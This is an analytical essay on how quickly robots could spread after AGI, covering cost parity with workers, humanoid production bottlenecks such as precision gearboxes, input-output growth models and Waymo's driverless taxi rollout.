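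A robot may also be worth buying long before it can do a worker's whole job. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how much of each vision task to automate. For a single firm, work accounting for about 11% of the pay for these tasks was worth automating, mostly by having AI do part of a task and people the rest. Near-perfect accuracy costs far more than good accuracy, so the last part of the work is often cheaper to leave to people. Similarly, a firm could save money with a robot that handles only the easy two-thirds of a job.

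### Who buys the first expensive robots

Robots get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them, but most customers won't buy them until they are cheap, so somebody has to pay the high early prices. The learning curve can be used to roughly estimate the total. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that manufacturers had built roughly 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. With a starting cost of $100,000 and a 20% learning rate, they would have to build about 3 million to reach $20,000. The total cost above $20,000 per robot along the way would be about $26 billion, which a large company or a government could afford. At a 10% learning rate, it would be about $2.8 trillion.

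Customers with unusual needs pay some of this cost. Research laboratories and marketing departments already do, and Unitree aimed its June price cut at developers and schools. Mines, nuclear plants and disaster-relief agencies could come next. These markets are small, though, and would soon run out of buyers if the learning rate were low.

Governments can pay too. Goldman Sachs mentions a Chinese state fund for robot research and development. Research money can improve designs, but it doesn't add production volume the way a large order or a subsidy for buyers would.

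Investors can cover losses for years if they expect a large market later. When Unitree sold shares to the public in August 2026, fewer than two in 10,000 online applications succeeded, according to Gasgoo's *Making 200,000 Yuan on a Single Winning Lot?* (2026). This demand shows how easily a robot company can raise money, but it is weaker evidence of what investors think of robots. Newly listed Chinese shares had been rising by an average of 276% on their first day, so investors had reason to apply whatever they thought of robots.

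AGI would weaken the circularity by making expensive robots more useful. At half human speed, the example robot is worth $100,000 only to an employer whose workers cost more than about $34 an hour. If better control let it work at human speed, that threshold would fall to about $17. At $220,000, the installed price of a purchased Digit, the threshold at human speed would be $35. Employers in rich countries could then buy the first capable robots without a subsidy, and their orders would bring the price down for countries where workers cost $5 an hour.

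## How many robots would matter and how fast they could be built

Once employers want to buy robots, manufacturers still have to build enough of them for deployment at scale, which could mean a million or a billion. A million would be about 50 times the number of humanoids built by the end of 2025, but would add little to the world's supply of labour.

### Converting robots into workers

Thresholds are easier to judge when they are converted into the number of workers who would produce the same output:

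worker-equivalents = N × H × q / 2,080

N is the number of robots in use, H is the hours each works per year, and q is its output relative to a human worker's, with H and q taken from the cost formula. A standard American work year is 2,080 hours. A robot that works one shift at half human speed therefore counts as half a worker, and one that works 120 hours a week at human speed counts as three. Current practice is closer to half a worker, since MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

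The United States has 155.5 million wage and salary jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The Bureau's *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages* divide jobs into 22 groups, eight of which are mostly physical: transport and moving, food preparation, production, healthcare support, construction, repair, cleaning and groundskeeping, and farming. These eight account for about 39% of jobs, or 61 million. They leave out nurses and hairdressers, and the survey doesn't cover the self-employed or most farms. According to the Bureau, a similar share of American jobs, about 35%, require medium or heavy strength, which would be about 55 million jobs.

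The worldwide estimate is rougher. UN News (2026) reports that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labour force, are unemployed, which implies that about 3.6 billion people have work. Agriculture employed 916 million people in 2023, according to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. If 39% of other workers do physical work, as in the United States, there are about 2 billion physical workers worldwide, including those in agriculture. The true number is probably higher, because poorer countries have fewer office jobs.

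| Robots in use | Worker-equivalents | Compared with 61 million US physical jobs | Compared with 2 billion physical jobs worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5–3 million | 1–5% | 0.03–0.15% |
| 10 million | 5–30 million | 8–49% | 0.3–1.5% |
| 100 million | 50–300 million | 0.8–5 times as many | 2.5–15% |
| 1 billion | 0.5–3 billion | 8–49 times as many | 25–150% |

One million robots working single shifts at half speed would do less work than America's 757,000 electricians. Ten million could transform one large country if they were all there, but spread across the world, they would do at most 1.5% of the world's physical work. A hundred million could match the whole American physical workforce, and a billion could rival the world's.

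The last column probably understates the economic effect of the first 100 million robots. Employers in rich countries have the most reason to buy robots, and an hour of work there usually produces more than an hour on a small farm in a poor country.

### Five million industrial robots

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 in 2025, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

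World economic growth didn't speed up noticeably as the stock of industrial robots doubled. One reason is that these robots are narrow, so each one raises output only at its own station. The other is that there are only 5 million of them. Even if each did the work of three people, together they would do less than 1% of the world's physical work. The lack of a growth surge is therefore good evidence that a few million robots are too few to speed up world growth noticeably, but little evidence of what 100 million general-purpose robots would do.

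### Who buys humanoids now

Humanoid production is starting from a much lower base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* also gives the figure of about 16,000 for 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and projects over 50,000 for the year. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports at least 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000. If the full-year projection is right, shipments will have tripled since 2025, a doubling time of about seven months.

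Other counts differ by about a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry committee that counted more than 40,000 from China alone. Firms may disagree about what counts as a humanoid, or whether to include robots that a maker keeps for its own use. Using the highest count instead of the lowest moves a forecast by only one doubling, or several months at the current pace.

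More importantly, few of these robots do productive work. Counterpoint found that over 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and producing training data, and 19% to service and guide work. Another 13% went to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore got about 4,000 humanoids in six months. If each did half a worker's job, they would replace about 2,000 people. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues.

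The share of humanoids in useful jobs seems to be rising. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate from the research firm IDC that about 30% of first-half shipments went into real-world work, up from 16% in 2025. It also cites a prediction from the consultancy Gartner that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

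Counting all 50,000 humanoids therefore overstates the starting point. If only the 18% in factories and warehouses count, production starts at about 9,000 a year and needs two and a half more doublings to reach any given level than it would from 50,000. At nine months per doubling, that adds nearly two years. The delay would be shorter if factories that now build small robots for shows could switch to stronger ones.

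Market analysts expect steady growth in humanoid shipments. In April, IDC (2026) forecast more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, and by October its forecast was above 750,000, according to Sellers. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 a year for China's market by 2030. Morgan Stanley has repeatedly raised its forecasts. If production grew at a constant rate to IDC's higher figure, there would be about 1.5 million humanoids in the world by the end of 2030, which is above the lowest threshold in the table but far below the next.

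### How much a surge in demand could speed up production

These forecasts describe a market in which robots improve gradually. Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks and demand became almost unlimited. They start with current growth:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
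| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million robots a year, a projection they call much more speculative than those for other robots. That is a hundred times IDC's forecast for 2030. Humanoid production started from a tiny base, so growth will probably fall well below the trend.

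They then looked at how much past emergencies sped up the production of complex goods. The table gives the factor by which yearly production grew before and after each shock, and the ratio between the two.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
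| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

In Denain and Rivière's scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year and production is growing 2.5-fold a year (doubling every nine months). They apply a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, the range in the cases they consider most comparable. This raises annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, and after three years production reaches roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

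The result depends heavily on the choice of case, with the slowest of the six giving about 5 million and the fastest about 320 million. The high figure isn't credible, because it comes from synthetic rubber, which grew so fast by starting from almost nothing, and even then the industry took four years to build. Wars are also an imperfect guide to commercial demand, because a wartime government can order a car company to make tanks and no robot buyer has that power. But a machine that can replace manual workers might attract far more money than any of these programmes did.

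### Factories

The study also estimates production from buildings and parts, because growth rates don't show which part of the production process would be the first to limit output. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a humanoid factory would take six to nine months to build in China if cost didn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an old car plant is quicker than building a new factory. Ford switched a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

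To estimate how many factories the world would need, they start with RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot plant in Oregon, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it could make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people.

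RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so this estimate depends on output rising at least twelvefold in the same building. The similarity to car factories makes that believable. Even if the world needed three times as many plants as estimated, it could manage to build 60 large ones.

### Gearboxes

Most robot parts are already plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière divide the world's output of each part by the number in one fairly basic humanoid:

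| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that bear heavy loads | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every other buyer went without. Replacing a humanoid's legs with wheels would save some of these reducers, but not the ones in the elbows.

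Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 Optimus robots a week, according to Sellers. That is just over a million a year, twice the limit set by the world's supply of planetary reducers. Optimus may also need more reducers than a basic humanoid because it has about 50 actuators in each hand. Denain and Rivière estimate that if the industry adopted hands that complex, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Three times as many would lower the limit to about 170,000 robots a year.

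If roboticists are right that skilled work requires better hands, the robots that can do the widest range of jobs will be the hardest to mass-produce. Robots for warehouse and light factory work could avoid much of this problem by using simple grippers.

Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but manufacturers can make them without the clean rooms that chips need, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum. If demand surges, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

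### What the study implies for each threshold

Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, because factories and reducers both take time to build. Denain and Rivière conclude that production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, three years after the surge in demand. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands.

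Those are annual production rates, and fewer robots would be in use because most of the growth comes late. If production stays flat through 2028 and then climbs steadily to between 5 and 10 million a year, about 3 to 5 million humanoids will exist at the end of 2030. They could do at most a quarter of America's physical work, or less than 1% of the world's.

The study stops there, but the next table extends its middle case. It assumes that production reaches 7.5 million robots a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every one or two years. It doesn't account for robots that wear out.

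| Humanoids in existence | Years after the surge, if production then doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 2 |
| 10 million | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 100 million | 6 | 8 |
| 1 billion | 9.5 | 14 |

The time to reach the first two thresholds depends almost entirely on factories and gearboxes. How soon there could be a billion robots depends mostly on how long rapid growth can continue, and the study provides little evidence on this.

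### A billion robots a year

Todd thinks robot production could reach about a billion a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at around 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. A robot weighs about 80 kg, so the same mass would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that only half of this capacity converts successfully to making robots, which leaves about 840 million, and he rounds up to a billion.

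Todd's figure is a hundred times more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible, but the two estimates cover different periods. If production grew 5.5-fold a year from 200,000, the fastest pace in their historical range, it would pass a billion in the fifth year. At their slowest pace, it would reach about 110 million by then. Wartime growth rates therefore don't rule out Todd's figure. The disagreement is about whether factories and suppliers could sustain the fastest rate for five years.

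Measuring a car factory's capacity by weight rather than floor space raises the estimate of how many robots it could make by a factor of about ten. Todd uses weight, so by his figures a plant could make nearly 19 robots in place of each car, or about nine after his 50% reduction. Denain and Rivière use floor space, and by their figures a robot needs about as much of it as a car. Converting every car plant in the world would then give around 80 million humanoids a year. Floor space is probably the better guide, because much of a car's weight is sheet metal that presses can stamp quickly, while an 80 kg humanoid has dozens of motors, gearboxes and sensors, and someone has to fit and test each one.

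Parts are the other big difference. A billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times the current supply of planetary reducers and 220 times the supply of servo motors. Some car suppliers could presumably switch to cutting gears for robots, but converting assembly plants alone wouldn't provide the parts. Todd says an input such as a particular sensor might become the bottleneck, and he asks readers who know about manufacturing how feasible the conversion is.

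He also estimates a slower path without car factories, in which going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years if production doubled annually. That falls within Lee's range of 10 to 20 years from prototype to large scale. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than has been possible historically, which would shorten the 17 years to between 2 and 9. The fast end would require production to double every five or six weeks, far less time than it takes to build a factory, so the slow end is much easier to believe.

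### Robots and AI that help build robots

Todd's estimate allows for help from AI and robots, while Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion. They mostly leave out robots that build other robots, because that feedback would begin only once many capable robots were at work. They expect the feedback to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production.

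Their own staffing figures support that order of events. Making 10 million humanoids a year takes at most 160,000 people to build and run the factories. The world can easily find that many, so replacing them with robots would save little time at first. At the same ratios, making a billion a year would take 8 to 16 million people, while the United States has about 9 million production workers. Robots that could build and staff factories would matter a great deal at that scale, but determining whether the feedback could keep accelerating requires models of the whole economy.

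AI engineers could help ease the reducer shortage before robots built anything. They could design joints that need fewer precision gears, find faults in new production lines, or control simple grippers well enough that a robot doesn't need a complex hand. But someone would still have to put up the buildings, then install and test the machinery, which takes about six months in even the fastest projects in China. If AGI caused the surge in demand, Denain and Rivière's estimates would therefore be most reliable for the first year or two and probably too slow after that.

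## Economic growth as the end point

Robots matter to the economy because of what they produce, so some authors measure the lag by a change in total output instead of a number of robots. Binder, for example, estimates that a fully automated economy would need about four years to double its energy output. The lag would be much shorter if he measured machinery instead, and longer if he counted from AGI and robots then took years to master the work.

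### An economy that makes its own workers

Extra factories would be of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them. According to Binder, this is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and why most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots did the work, factories could build more robots as well as other machines, and most output could go into expanding capacity. Growth would then depend on how fast the whole stock of machines could reproduce itself.

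Binder estimates that speed from the same input-output tables he used to identify the industries a robot economy needs. The entry for aluminium, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into it. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of America's steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

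A toy economy makes only machines and robots, which never wear out. In a year, three machines and two robots can build four new machines, while one machine and two robots can build four new robots.

If the economy starts with 100 machines and 100 robots, 75 of the machines and 50 of the robots can build 100 more machines in a year, while the rest build 100 more robots. Both stocks can keep doubling every year, and no other mix can grow faster for long. If people took half of the output for themselves, both stocks would grow by 50% a year and take about 20 months to double.

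A real economy starts with the wrong mix of machines and robots. If it has 100 machines and 20 robots, the quickest way to catch up is to build only robots in the first year, even though that leaves 90 machines idle.

| | Machines | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 |
| After 1 year | 100 | 60 |
| After 2 years | 140 | 140 |
| After 3 years | 280 | 280 |

The robots triple in the first year, but the machines take about two and a half years to double. When "output" doubles therefore depends on which of the two is counted.

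In part 1 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder does the same calculation for 398 US industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The equation is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx + c

- x is the yearly output of every industry.
- Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car.
- Dx replaces buildings and equipment that wear out.
- gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g.
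- c is what people consume.

Setting c to zero gives the maximum growth rate. The next table converts Binder's rates into doubling times.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, factories run as they do now | 1.1 years |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and AI computing costs money too | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 2.1 years |
| $30,000 robots, factories run around the clock | 0.9 years |
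| The same, with costlier mining and energy, and building delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the growing output | 2.2 years |

The price of robots makes little difference to growth, because building them takes only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Binder assumes that robots work nonstop at human speed, so each one replaces about four workers. A robot that worked one shift at half speed would cost eight times as much per unit of work. That is still less than the tenfold increase in cost that Binder considers, with which the economy doubles in about two years.

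### The first doubling takes longer

These growth rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. In part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition, using a simpler version of the tables with 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides where to invest, and each sector can produce only as much as its existing buildings and equipment allow. Robots and AI replace the workers, but production methods and consumption stay as they are today.

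The table shows how many years energy output, which Binder measures by the utilities sector, takes to grow.

| Energy output compared with today | Free labour | Robots and computing cost money | The same, with capital running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first, because by then the economy has most of the machinery it needs.

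These figures assume that a new factory starts work as soon as somebody pays for it. Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic if robots build day and night, which raises the 2.4 years to about four. For factories that keep today's hours, he gives no figure that includes delays, but it would have to be more than 4.3 years.

All these results count time from full automation, when robots can already do the work of producing goods cheaply. If AGI arrived in 2030 and robots took another three years to reach that point, the model's four-year estimate would mean that energy output doubled around 2037, seven years after AGI. Binder mentions two complications that he left out. Investors might hesitate at first, which would add time, but the economy might also have shifted towards robots and factories before full automation, which would save some.

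### Why energy, and what other measures would show

Binder chose energy because all production requires it and because it is the slowest to expand of the sectors that rapid growth depends on. Power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output. Energy is also already a large part of the economy, which leaves less room to expand it by diverting resources from elsewhere.

Machinery, at the other extreme, makes up 1.1% of US output today but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy, so the planner expands it first and its output doubles in months. Metals behave similarly. With the same model and assumptions, a forecaster who counted the lag as over when machinery output doubled could therefore report a lag of less than a year. That doubling would be a useful early sign of rapid growth but a poor measure of the size of the economy, much like the tripling of robots in the toy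 example.

The robot stock passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight if capital runs around the clock. Since each robot replaces about four workers, 20 million would do more work than all 61 million Americans in mostly physical jobs. Binder compares this path with Epoch AI's production estimates and finds them broadly similar, apart from an initial delay while the first robot factories open. But his path is more aggressive, because his model covers only the United States while Epoch AI's estimates cover the whole world.

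Part of the reason is that 71 sectors are too few to show a shortage of one component. Binder represents robot manufacturing as a blend of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, according to the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The model therefore can't show a shortage of precision gearboxes, which could hold back humanoid production for years. When a reader suggested that advanced chips might be a bottleneck, Binder was sceptical but acknowledged that he could be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector.

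The growth rate also depends on the energy source. Binder calculates in part 1 that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. With factories running around the clock, switching to nuclear power or to solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the long-run doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5 years. He agreed with another reader that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the solar figure is probably optimistic with today's technology.

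### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought measures growth in robots rather than energy. It expects this growth to start after AI has begun to improve itself, because mental work is easier to automate than physical work. There is more data on how people do mental work, and software can do it without dealing with the physical world. Physical growth would also be slower, partly because companies would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design. Forethought guesses that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

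Forethought bases its estimate of how fast robots could multiply at first on how long today's factories take to produce their own value. In 2022, US manufacturing added about half as much value as its buildings and equipment were worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

As a check, Forethought works out how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did the work of six people each earning $40,000 a year would pay for itself in five months. New factories would be expensive, especially if companies had to build them in weeks, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI engineers would lower it to about one year.

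Forethought is less definite about the real world, where it expects the first doublings to take "a few years, rather than months or decades". That is easier to defend than a single year, because the last doubling of the world's robots took six years, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years per doubling when demand was high.

A doubling time also can't be converted into a lag without a starting number. If the number of robots doubles every year, reaching 20 million takes two years from the 5 million robots now in factories, but eight from the roughly 70,000 humanoids that manufacturers will have built by the end of 2026. Binder's four years falls in between because his robots start near zero but at first double much more often than once a year, since existing industry builds the first ones.

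### What would speed it up

Forethought expects growth to accelerate as experience makes robots easier to build. If a robot took half as much effort to build, the stock could grow twice as fast. Based on other industries, Forethought thinks each halving of effort would take between one and five doublings of the stock. If it took three, and the first doubling lasted a year, eight doublings would take five years, rather than the eight years they would take without any learning.

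Building delays weaken this effect. In part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives a simple formula for an economy with one kind of capital:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here a is the growth rate without delays, and L is the delay in years. Without a delay, raising a from 1 to 4 shortens the doubling time from eight months to two. With a half-year delay, the same increase shortens it only from twelve months to five. Construction time therefore matters more when the economy could otherwise grow faster.

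Binder estimates that better use of existing technology could also cut the long-run doubling time to between four and eight months. An automated company wouldn't need offices, for example. It could buy cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. It could even return to older methods. A steel mill from 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery, which is a good trade if labor is cheap. Binder is more confident about eliminating offices than about the other changes.

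Forethought expects existing factories to switch to making robots, which would speed up the first doublings. But when Binder let his planner scrap or convert existing buildings and equipment, energy output doubled at most a few months sooner. Most of that capital is still in use, and much of what the planner could spare is housing. Both can be right, because a converted car plant can produce robots but does little to expand the power supply.

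Forethought estimates, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, that doubling times could eventually fall to a limit of days or weeks. Doubling that fast would require technology far beyond today's, so the limit has little bearing on when the first doubling will happen.

### Tasks that still need people

Binder again argues that people could do the tasks machines can't, which would allow output to grow twentyfold if one task in twenty still needed people. By the same arithmetic, output could double even if people still did half of the tasks. The fact that machines can't do everything is therefore a weak objection to the first doubling, provided that workers can get to the remaining jobs and learn them.

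Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, project much slower growth because they treat tasks as weak links, meaning that unlimited output of most tasks can't make up for a shortage of one. They estimate how quickly American businesses have automated tasks and extrapolate from that. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

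These results conflict less than they seem to. Binder's twentyfold figure also treats every task as essential, and it differs mainly because he starts counting once machines can do nearly everything, while Jones and Tonetti include the decades it takes to get there. Much of their slow growth therefore occurs during the capability and cost-parity delays. Their timing is also uncertain, because they used an AI research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated, a measurement they call "heroic". Trammell and Korinek agree with Binder about what happens after full automation, concluding that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

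### Slow adoption and regulation

Most economists expect far slower growth even with capable robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) asked 69 of them to imagine that by 2030 robots could do all the tasks in autonomous factories and most of the work in homes. Their median forecast for US economic growth was about 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in 20 years. For energy output to double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year.

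Some of the gap comes from what each side measures. The economists forecast GDP, which gives goods less weight as they become cheaper, and Binder avoids GDP for that reason. But the economists' explanations were mostly about speed. They said that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and robotic factories take years to build, and that human work would remain a bottleneck in some industries.

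Binder has argued that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. That doesn't fit this survey, which told the economists to assume very capable robots. The economists evidently think firms would be slow to use the robots. Binder replies that AGI would spread more like a wave of skilled immigrants than like the car, because it could fit into existing firms, while cars had to wait for new roads and petrol stations. This is convincing for office work, but less so for a robot that needs a new building and a grid connection.

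Regulation could slow growth further. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview for Forethought's podcast, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable, because a state or country that bans the robots loses the factories and profits to its neighbour. This argument better supports the claim that growth will happen eventually than the claim that it will happen soon. Permits alone could cause a substantial delay. With half of output invested and capital running around the clock, raising the average building delay from half a year to a full year postpones the first doubling of energy from 4.3 years to 5.8.

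The person who reposted the interview on a discussion forum objected that Binder's work shows rapid growth is possible but says little about how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of the transition model, because its planner always makes the best choice for long-run growth and no real economy does. Better production methods could offset some of the time lost to worse choices, but four years is still closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

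### Who would save, and who would buy

Rapid growth also requires people to invest much of what the economy produces instead of consuming it, but Binder finds that growth is still fast at lower investment rates. With capital running around the clock and no building delays, energy output doubles in 2.6 years if people invest half of what the economy produces, 3.8 years if they invest 30%, and just under six years if they invest 20%. Investing more than about 70% doesn't speed up growth further, because the machinery industry can't expand any faster.

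A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose investors put a share s of today's output into a separate robot economy, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the robot economy matches today's economy after

t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

Since s appears only inside a logarithm, even a large change in investment has a modest effect on the number of years. Binder gets about five years if investors contribute 13% of output, and about twelve if they contribute 0.1%.

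A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a different problem, asking who would buy a car every other day. Other readers suggested that countries might use the output for an arms race. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Lack of demand is therefore unlikely to prevent the first three doublings, as long as the people who want the goods can pay for them.

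### Growth that few people would see

Binder's threshold leaves out most of the services people buy, since a robot economy can grow without them. In his main transition model, consumption doesn't grow at all. Energy output could double, and 20 million robots could be working in factories, mines and construction, while most people had never seen one in a home, hospital or shop.

That milestone would matter most to military planners, since an army depends on what its country can manufacture. For a family waiting for a robot to look after an elderly parent, the lag would not have ended. How much longer they would have to wait depends partly on how much of the new output goes to consumers. If half of it does, Binder expects the supply of consumer goods and services to double every 20 months once rapid growth is under way. But that helps the family only if robots have learned to give care safely,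 and the growth model doesn't predict when they will.

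## How the three delays combine: driverless taxis and a worked scenario

The capability, cost-parity and deployment delays all start on the day AGI arrives, so they overlap. In the electrician example, robots first wire a building two years after AGI, undercut electricians on cost after six years, and number ten million after eleven. Adding the three delays would wrongly give 19 years, because it would count the first two years three times and the next four years twice.

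The work behind the delays can also overlap, as Binder expects of designing robots and manufacturing them. Suppose engineers need three years to make robots capable, and manufacturers need six years to build ten million of them. If the manufacturers wait for the engineers, the world has ten million capable robots after nine years. If both start at once, and the early robots only need new software, it takes six years. With C for the engineers' time and M for the manufacturers' time:

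max(C, M) ≤ years until there are enough capable robots ≤ C + M

How the three delays combine depends on how much manufacturers invest before anyone knows which robots will work. Agility has already built a plant far bigger than its output needs, and sales for entertainment and research are giving manufacturers experience that lowers the cost of humanoids before the robots are much use. Investing early in gearboxes, which almost any robot needs, is safer than building a production line for one particular hand, which could be worthless if a better hand comes along.

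Robots can't reach cost parity with workers until they can do the work, but they can be deployed at scale before or after they reach cost parity. Driverless taxis and delivery robots, which are further along than humanoids, seem to have gone through these steps in different orders.

### Waymo's first eleven years

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. On 20 October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through residential streets in Austin in what Waymo (2023) calls the world's first fully autonomous ride. The car was a small prototype with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 miles an hour.

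| Date | What Waymo's cars were doing | Years since the first ride |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | One passenger rides alone in Austin | 0 |
| November 2017 | Test cars drive near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat | 2 |
| Summer 2019 | A few hundred selected customers near Phoenix get driverless rides | 4 |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix | 5 |
| 2024 | Anyone can book a ride in San Francisco and Los Angeles | 9 |
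| October 2026 | Service covers 15 US metropolitan areas | 11 |

When Waymo began the 2017 tests, it planned to invite members of the public for driverless trips "over the next few months" (Waymo, 2017), but selected customers didn't get them until the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Those customers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2020, before the service opened to the public that October, only 5 to 10% of rides were driverless (Waymo, 2020). The capability date for driverless taxis could therefore be 2015, 2019 or 2020, depending on whether the milestone is one trip, a trial with selected customers or a public service.

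In Cotra and Lee, Lee attributes the delay to the last fraction of a percent of cases. He recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

### Waymo's fleet, rides and costs in late 2026

By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Its expansion was speeding up. In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities by the count in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

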